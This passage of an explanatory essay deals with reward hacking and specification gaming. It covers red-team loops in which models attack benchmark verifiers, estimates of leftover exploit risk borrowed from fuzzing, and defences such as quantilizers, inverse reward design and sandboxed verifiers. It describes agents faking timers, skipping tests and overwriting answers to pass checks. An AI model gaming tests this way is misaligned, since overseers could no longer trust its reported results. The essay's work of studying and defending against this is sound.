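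The Terminal Bench figures are closer to the first reading. Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of attempts. If those successes had been spread evenly across tasks, it would have beaten about 32% of the tasks at least once, but it beat 17.6%. Most of the remaining weakness is therefore in a minority of tasks, though three failures on a task don't show whether it belongs to that minority.

How low the bound needs to be depends on how many attempts the optimizer will get. Over N attempts, the chance of at least one exploit is at most Np. To keep that below 5% using the 3/n bound, a team needs

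n ≥ 60N.

If an agent will attempt a task only once, the loop can stop after about 60 failed attacks. If the agent will train on the task for 1,000 attempts, the number rises to about 60,000, and training would reinforce any exploit the agent found.

### Whether the next exploit will be new

When the adversary keeps finding exploits, a team can instead ask whether it is still finding new kinds. Ecologists face a similar question when they collect insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme applied their methods to *fuzzers*, programs that test software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. A species might be a path through the tested software's code, and each input that takes that path is a specimen.

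The estimate he relies on comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n finds, the chance that the next find is of a new kind is about

f₁ / n.

Suppose the parcel robot's designers search 20 times under F d, from different starting positions, without patching between searches. They find eight throws, five drops, two pushes and five other exploits, each of a different kind. Five kinds appeared only once in the 20 finds, so the estimate is 5/20, or 25%.

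If you set aside one of the 20 finds, its kind is missing from the other 19 only if that kind appeared once, which is true for five of the 20. Those five would have been new given all the others, so their share of the total, a quarter, is a good estimate of the chance that the next find will be a new kind.

This is the chance for each find, not for each attempt. If the 20 finds took 100 attempts, the next attempt has about a 5% chance of turning up a new kind. Another formula in Böhme's paper, which also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice, estimates the number still missing:

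((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂).

Here the formula gives about 12 more kinds beyond the eight already found. This estimate is rough because f₂ is 1, and ecologists treat the formula as a lower bound.

Böhme illustrates the method with a week-long test of an image-processing library. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. The time since the last new path would have misled the tester, because it fell from 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark to 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark even though new paths had become much rarer. A rule that stops after three failures in a row has a similar weakness, because it considers only the latest attempts.

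The estimate can't directly use exploits found in a patching loop. Every successful patch blocks the exploit just found, so nearly every find is of a new kind and the estimate stays near 100%. Someone has to collect many exploits against a fixed specification, as Zhong and colleagues did in their audit, which found about 11 per affected task.

The estimate also depends on what we count as one kind of exploit. A fuzzer can sort inputs by the path each one takes through the program, but exploits have no such ready-made categories. The three fakes in the virtual-display task are three kinds if sorted by mechanism and one if sorted by purpose.

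### Adversaries that adapt

Böhme's method assumes that the chance of sampling each kind stays fixed. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they keep any input that found something new and try variations on it. In his example, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the library's statements after ten minutes. The method forecast that coverage would reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. Some programs also seemed to have no new paths left until the fuzzer happened to find the right file identifier, after which many more appeared.

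Böhme found that this error shrinks over a long test, because new discoveries, and the changes they cause, become rarer. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimates systematically and substantially understate the remaining risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level. The paper offers new estimators that account for this bias.

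An adversary in a patching loop departs further from the assumption than an adaptive fuzzer does. It learns from its failed attempts, much as the fuzzer learns from its finds, but each patch also changes the specification. A patch can turn an exploit that the adversary hardly ever tried into the easiest one left. So there is no general reason to expect the error to shrink with time, and an estimate made before a patch doesn't apply to the patched version.

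The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, consider inputs that each reach many pieces of code at once. If the first input reaches 23 pieces, all 23 have appeared once, and dividing by one input gives a "probability" of 23. They instead count the inputs that reach any piece of code seen only once, which gives one input out of one. In their tests, using the older estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time. The same correction suits exploits. A single run that fakes the timer, skips tests and overwrites the answers should count as one new find rather than three.

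All of these figures also apply only to cases the search can reach. For example, an adversary limited to twenty-step runs can't test longer ones.

### When the optimizer gets stronger

Let B be the set of behaviours the optimizer can reach and S the set the specification allows. The loop ends when the authors accept the best behaviour in B ∩ S. Suppose B later grows to B′. The best behaviour in B′ ∩ S scores at least as well as the old one, because the old one is still available. If the new one scores strictly better, it comes from outside B, and nobody has judged it.

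Suppose the warehouse fits the parcel robot with a faster wrist, so the robot can now knock a parcel up from the foot of the shelf in nine steps, while the carry still takes ten. The unchanged specification still rejects every stored exploit and accepts the carry, but the shortest run it accepts is now an exploit. Attempting a proof over a model that included this movement would have revealed the problem. A proof over the original five behaviours is still valid, but it doesn't cover the new movement.

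The set of submissions a language model could produce may not grow with capability, since even a weak model could in principle type out any exploit. The chance that a model will do so changes from one model to the next, so a bound from an old model's failures gives no bound for a new model.

One precaution is to give the adversary more information than the optimizer will have. Zeng and colleagues ran their loop with and without letting the hacker read the verifier, then had the stronger Opus 5 attack both versions without that access. The table gives Opus 5's success rate on Terminal Bench, in percent of attempts.

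| Round | Hacker could read the verifier | Hacker couldn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 24.2 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 24.2 |
| 15 | 12.1 | 25.8 |

Without access, the loop made no progress after round 5, which a team watching only its own hacker could have mistaken for success. Zhong and colleagues recommend withdrawing access for the last rounds, so that the loop finishes against the kind of attacker the verifier will face. But three failures by an uninformed hacker are weaker evidence than three by an informed one, so this makes sense only as an extra test.

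Another precaution is to test the finished verifier with stronger models, preferably several, that took no part in the loop. On the patched Terminal Bench tasks, informed attacks succeeded in 40% of attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49% by GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% by Opus 5. Once a team starts patching the exploits that a test model finds, that model's success rate is no longer evidence about attackers that weren't used in the loop.

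Today's models can't show what next year's will find, so the loop has to run again after each gain in capability. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation as the optimizer is unlikely to miss much, because similar training gives both models similar ideas, and they suggest updating the hacker periodically. That seems reasonable for an agent taking a test, but less convincing for one that has trained on the task for thousands of attempts and may have learned tricks that a fresh model of the same generation wouldn't think of. This approach also doesn't protect against exploits that people devise and pass on to agents.

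### Before deployment and in use

If a team runs the loop before anyone relies on the specification, a missed exploit that turns up in a later round needs only one more patch. Zhong and colleagues describe the usual practice as reactive. Someone discovers an exploit in a submission, removes the submission and patches that verifier. By then, people may have relied on the score, or a model may have trained on the reward. In one public archive of KernelBench results, at least nine of ten sampled submissions matched a known exploit that speeds up the submission with less precise arithmetic but doesn't allow the reference program the same setting.

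A lack of reports from users is also much weaker evidence than failed attacks. Suppose an exploit occurs with probability p in each use and somebody notices it with probability q. If nobody has reported one in n uses, the 3/n rule applies to the product pq, so the bound on p is 3/(nq). After 1,000 uses, the bound is 0.3% if reviewers would catch every exploit, but 30% if they would catch only one in a hundred. And q may be lowest for the exploits that matter most, since reviewers are more likely to suspect a very large speedup than a doubling.

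Patching a specification while the system is in use also requires that the people who wrote it can still change it. In Yudkowsky's happiness example, the programmers can no longer do this by the time the AI finds its last plan.

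## What can be done instead of adding another clause?

Patching works only if somebody finds each exploit while the specification can still be changed. Other methods try to block exploits that nobody has found yet. Some restrict the optimizer more broadly, and others make it rely less on the exact wording of its specification.

### Allow only approved kinds of behaviour

A clause forbids one kind of behaviour and leaves everything else open. The Arbital entry on nearest unblocked strategies ends with Yudkowsky's recommendation that AI systems choose among approved kinds of strategy, rather than among all conceivable plans minus a list of banned ones.

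The approved kinds have to come from examples, and a companion entry, Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, explains how to generalize from them cautiously. Suppose someone has a set of numbers in mind and tells you that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. Four rules fit these answers:

| Rule | How many numbers it admits |
| --- | --- |
| All odd numbers | infinitely many |
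| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The first rule is the simplest, but it admits −1 and 9<sup>999</sup>, which are nothing like the examples. The last rule admits nothing new. A *conservative* category falls between the two and admits as few cases as it can while staying simple.

For the parcel robot, the authors could record 50 deliveries by a skilled operator, in which the gripper always holds the parcel from pickup until it rests on the shelf. A learner that looks for the simplest rule might return only F s, while a conservative one would keep every simple condition that the recordings share, including the unbroken hold. None of the four exploits meets that condition, so the conservative learner's rule excludes them all before anyone has seen one.

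To see why this helps with similar exploits, let V(x) be the value that the authors place on behaviour x, and suppose that V changes by at most K per unit of distance. If every approved example is worth at least v, and every allowed behaviour lies within a distance δ of some example, then

V(x) ≥ v − Kδ

for anything the optimizer can choose, however hard it searches. A patch gives no such guarantee. It removes a region around one exploit, and the behaviours outside that region can be arbitrarily bad.

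The guarantee is weak if K is large. Arbital's example is an AI that has to make a burrito that people can safely eat. A burrito with a trace of botulinum toxin has almost the same composition by weight as a good one but a very different value. Designers who rely on forbidden examples may show the AI a burrito with botulinum and find that it still allows ricin or radioactive iodine. A rule that stays close to five good burritos might exclude all three poisons without naming them, but only if it compares ingredients, not appearance. The entry therefore proposes that the AI generalize over actual burritos rather than pictures of them.

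The same caution can apply to the way a plan reaches its goal. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, because people usually do it that way, rather than build a tiny machine to assemble one. If an unusual step would be much better, the planner could flag it and ask the user.

This approach excludes useful behaviour that doesn't resemble the examples. Arbital describes an AI that has to move a box across a room in a video game. It can fly, but it walks because the human players it has watched all walked. The parcel robot would likewise ignore a new conveyor belt. Zeng and colleagues' list of files that may enter the verifier's container is a small approved list, and shortening it caused an honest program to fail. The list is practical evidence that blocking everything not approved can stop many exploits at once, but it covers only files. Conservative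 categories of behaviour are supported only by argument and toy examples.

One reader commented on the entry that this might just be an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. Yudkowsky replied that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about, so the AI may lack the information it needs to work out what they meant and therefore has to stay very close to the approved cases. He also concedes that a powerful search might find something dangerous inside a conservative category.

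### Learn the rule behind several patches

One proposal is to give the system all the patches as examples and have it infer what they have in common. Suppose a cleaning robot hurries through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones after it breaks a blue one, and go on to add other colors and patterns. The aim is for the robot to infer from these patches that it shouldn't break vases.

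Even the first patch requires some generalization, since it has to cover white vases in every room and every kind of light. The much more ambitious hope behind the proposal is that a varied enough set of patches would let an AI infer prohibitions that resemble none of them, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. Its author worries that the AI might instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

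One of the two objections readers raised was that people already patch at a sensible level. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones. The reply was that the vases only illustrate the problem, and that the narrowness of realistic patches would be harder to notice.

The other objection was that neural networks tend to generalize smoothly, so a network that learns to avoid a punished action would avoid similar ones too. This helps when the unwanted rule is more complicated than the intended one, as "don't break white vases" is more complicated than "don't break vases". It doesn't help when the unwanted rule is simpler. For example, if people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits all its training data.

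The parcel robot shows both the promise and the difficulty. Suppose a learner receives the carry and all four exploits together, and that a dropped parcel spends at least one step in the air. One formula that fits is

G(m → (h ∨ d)),

or "always, if the parcel is moving, the gripper is holding it or it is on the shelf". On these five runs, this one clause does the work of P1, P2 and P3′. It also rejects a run that those three clauses allow, in which the robot knocks the parcel up from the foot of the shelf with a closed gripper.

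But X(h U d) also fits the five runs. It requires the gripper to hold the parcel from the second step until the parcel is on the shelf. It has size 4 and the better formula has size 6, so a learner that prefers short formulas would choose it. The robot could then never deliver a parcel that takes it three steps to reach. One more good run, with the parcel a little farther away, would rule this formula out. So the learner needs varied good runs as well as a list of patches.

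Dai and colleagues recently applied this idea by turning known exploits into a memo of general advice for writing rubrics. The model that wrote the rubrics did the learning, not the one that exploited them. The memo's effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of their system.

### Treat the specification as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. An optimizer normally treats its specification as the definition of success.

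In one example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She tests it on grass and dirt, but it later encounters lava, which she never considered. The reward she wrote gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that optimizes that reward as written may drive into it.

Their formula assumes that designers usually write rewards that work in the environments they have in mind:

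P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true value of the resulting behaviour).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the behaviour is what the written reward would produce in the designer's own environment. The number β describes the designer's skill. If β is zero, the written reward gives no information about the true one, and if β is large, the designer almost always picks the best available reward. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

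No lava appeared in Alice's tests, so a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't tell which one she meant. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, and three possible extra scores for a step on lava are equally likely. A direct route takes five steps, two of them on lava, and a detour over dirt takes nine.

| Extra score per lava step | Direct route | Detour |
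| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| −1 | −7 | −9 |
| −4 | −13 | −9 |
| Average | −8.3 | −9 |
| Worst case | −13 | −9 |

A robot that maximizes average reward still drives through the lava, because planning on the average ignores the uncertainty, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. Their robot instead takes the detour, the route with the best worst case.

They tested the method on simulated grids that were 5% lava, after a design stage with no lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer had set rewards only for target, dirt and grass. Robots that inferred the true reward avoided lava better than the robot that took the written reward literally. In another test, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed during the design stage. On the new map, only one sensor detected the target on some squares, and the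 robot went to a target that both detected. All the methods did worse when the robot first sorted each square into a known type of terrain, because it could mistake lava for the target.

This handles similar exploits well if they all depend on something missing from the designer's tests, because the uncertainty covers the whole unfamiliar region. It would suit the parcel robot that gets a faster wrist after its designers have finished patching the specification. The specification gives no evidence about movements the old wrist couldn't make, so the robot should keep carrying the parcel or ask.

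Inverse reward design wouldn't have stopped the toss, though. The original arm could already throw when the authors wrote F d, so under the method's formula, F d is evidence that they like what it produces, which is throwing. The method protects against failures in new situations, but exploits that were available from the start still need patching.

Inverse reward design also has a drawback similar to that of conservative categories. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava, and they suggest that it should ask the designer follow-up questions. The true reward, or something close to it, must also be among the candidates the robot considers. Their candidates were weighted sums of known features, and their method solved a planning problem as part of the inference, which takes a lot of computation in complex environments.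 *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the restriction to weighted sums and requires only that the robot can put probabilities on the candidates and update them.

### Optimize less hard

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method that leaves the specification unchanged and weakens the search. A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution* of ordinary actions, such as the things a person would probably do. It ranks them by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it picks the best-scoring action the base distribution contains.

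Suppose that a human operator has delivered 1,000 parcels with the robot's arm. Most were slow carries, but a few were sloppy.

| Run | Steps | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toss | 6 | 1 |
| Drop | 7 | 9 |
| Push | 8 | 10 |
| Slide | 9 | 30 |
| Carry | 10 | 300 |
| Slower carry | 12 | 650 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the fastest 100 runs, which are the 50 exploits and 50 of the ordinary carries. The next table also shows the average loss if an exploit is as bad as 10 extra steps.

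| Method | Chance of a toss | Chance of any exploit | Average steps | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate the operator (q = 1) | 0.1% | 5% | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.2% | 10% | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| q = 0.1 | 1% | 50% | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| q = 0.01 | 10% | 100% | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| Always pick the fastest | 100% | 100% | 6.0 | 16.0 |

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. At q = 0.1, exploits can become at most ten times as common, and here they reach that limit, rising from 5% to 50%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the same bound for the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer, which is at most 10 times that of relying on its base distribution.

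The bound covers all exploits together, however many variants there are. The designers don't need to know that the drop or the slide exists. They need a base distribution in which exploits are rare, and the harder the quantilizer optimizes, the rarer exploits must be. In the table, a mild setting does slightly better than imitation, and anything stronger does worse.

MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to score either very high or very low. A system that only tries to do well enough might delegate the job to a system that maximizes, but a quantilizer would rarely do this if delegation is rare in its base distribution.

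*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats the true value of an action as its score plus a hidden part that the score omits, and assumes that the hidden part can only be negative. If demonstrators lose at most k on average through the hidden part, a quantilizer is guaranteed to lose at most k/q. The post *when to use quantilization* gives the intuition that demonstrators may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't often commit them. If the score can also underrate good actions without limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

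Carey tested the idea on three simple games in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, a one-legged robot had to move forward but was scored on how far it leaned forward, and the agent that maximized the score leaned and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agent in all three games. They did substantially better than plain imitation only with the one-legged robot and only at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two games. The guarantee applied only in video pinball, one of the games where they did worse than imitation. With few demonstrations, an agent can only approximate the top of the distribution, so the theory doesn't fully describe its behavior.

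### Stay close to a trusted policy

A related method keeps the optimizer but penalizes it for straying from a trusted policy. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a trusted one produces behaviour the designers already accept. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that a written reward usually tracks the true one in familiar situations but stops tracking it when an optimizer leaves them.

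In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The written reward is average speed, and the true goal is short journeys. Under normal driving, higher average speed means shorter journeys. But the optimized self-driving cars blocked the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic fast while the cars on the slip roads never got anywhere. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a penalty for unusual situations discourages the blocking, along with variants that nobody has listed.

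Let r be the correlation between written and true reward under the trusted policy, and let p be the new policy's gain in written reward, in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that its gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) × (p − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy has strayed from the trusted one. Calculating it means dividing how often the new policy visits each situation by how often the trusted policy does, subtracting one, and averaging the results over the new policy's visits. The formula doesn't apply to a policy that visits situations the trusted one never does.

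If we treat each whole run as one action, a quantilizer chooses some runs 1/q times as often as the base does and never chooses the rest, so χ² is 1/q − 1. Optimizing harder means lowering q, which raises the χ² penalty. If written scores also follow a bell curve, we can work out how good the written reward must be for the formula to guarantee any improvement.

| Share kept (q) | Gain in written reward (p) | χ² | Correlation needed |
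| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 |

Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and they subtract a penalty from the reward. The table shows the true reward in their four realistic tests; a higher reward is better.

| Test | Written reward alone | Trusted policy | Written reward with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
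| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −29.57 | −12.26 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | – |

Every policy did far worse than the trusted one without the penalty and better than it with the penalty. In traffic and insulin dosing, the penalized policy achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, so staying close to the trusted policy prevented most of the possible gain. The results also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose it that way.

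The insulin test shows why the penalty has to take into account the situations a policy leads to as well as its actions. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than usual each time, every dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with this method still visited some situations that the trusted policy never reached. They blame the second network, which had been trained too little to recognize these situations. Training it longer greatly reduced the problem. In two of their tests the network found no such situations, but they caution that it may have missed them.

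They also changed the objective. Their policy prepares for the worst reward that has correlation r with the written one, which gives a different lower bound on the true gain:

r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

This bound is positive exactly when the earlier one is, so both methods can guarantee an improvement in the same cases, but they favour different policies. In five environments, the new method did better in the worst case and stayed competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is less surprising than it sounds, because the method trains for worst-case performance. Liu and colleagues also left out of that figure any runs that reached situations unknown to the trusted policy, and reported them separately.

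Neither method gives a designer the value of r. Liu and colleagues say that no principled way of choosing it exists. They tried several values in each environment and settled on values from 0.3 to 0.9. One variant of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and finds the weights that would hurt the policy most. A designer might use those weights to decide what to patch first. The variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features that it hadn't trained with.

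Christiano's suggestion to avoid maximizing an explicit goal altogether goes further than any of these methods, all of which still use a written score.

### Make the exploit impossible

The optimizer chooses from B ∩ S, where B is the set of behaviours it can reach and S is the set the specification allows. Adding a clause shrinks S, but designers can also shrink B. Zeng and colleagues did this by moving each verifier into a container that the agent can't access, which blocked most published exploits before any patching.

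The warehouse could do the same to the parcel robot by limiting the arm's speed to half a metre per second. A parcel that leaves the gripper at that speed can rise only about a centimetre, and it travels about 23 centimetres sideways while falling one metre. The limit rules out tossing parcels from across the room, whatever angle or grip the robot tries, and nobody has to define a throw or decide when a release counts as early.

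The change removes only the exploits that depend on speed, so the drop, the push and the slide all remain possible. Similarly, moving the verifier barely hindered agents that could read it, because they had exploits that involved no tampering. A restriction can also interfere with honest work. A slow arm may miss its delivery times, and an agent that can't reach the test machine can't use it to debug its program. Designers also have to find every route to the thing they want to protect.

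### When patching is the better choice

A team can write a patch in an afternoon with one exploit and one honest solution, but each of these methods needs something more. A conservative category needs varied examples of good behaviour, inverse reward design needs a list of candidate rewards, and a quantilizer or a penalty needs a trusted source of ordinary behaviour.

Patching works best in small domains. If designers can list every relevant behaviour, as in tic-tac-toe, they can check that nothing similar to the exploit remains, and they don't have to forbid useful behaviour as a precaution. Patching also works well when many tasks share a verifier, as in KernelBench, because each repair protects all of them.

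Cheap detection and reversible errors matter as much as size. Suppose that a team will need N patches, that each costs c to write and test, and that each exploit happens u times before somebody notices it, doing damage D each time. The total cost is about

N × (c + uD).

With 11 exploits, $200 per patch and 20 occurrences of each exploit, a robot that ruins a $10 parcel every time costs the warehouse $4,400. If each occurrence did $10,000 of damage, the total would be about $2.2 million, and the cost of writing patches would hardly matter. It would then be better to slow the arm or restrict it to approved movements before switching it on. If the search is run in simulation, the damage per occurrence, D, is close to zero and the warehouse can afford many rounds of patching.

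Patching also works better with a good collection of honest runs to test each clause against. But a team without one isn't in a much better position to use the alternatives, since most of them learn from the same kind of example.

Teams can also combine the methods. For example, a robot that normally keeps to approved movements could flag an unusual plan before carrying it out. If the team rejects the plan, they have a counterexample that did no damage. If they accept it, they have another good run to test the next clause against.
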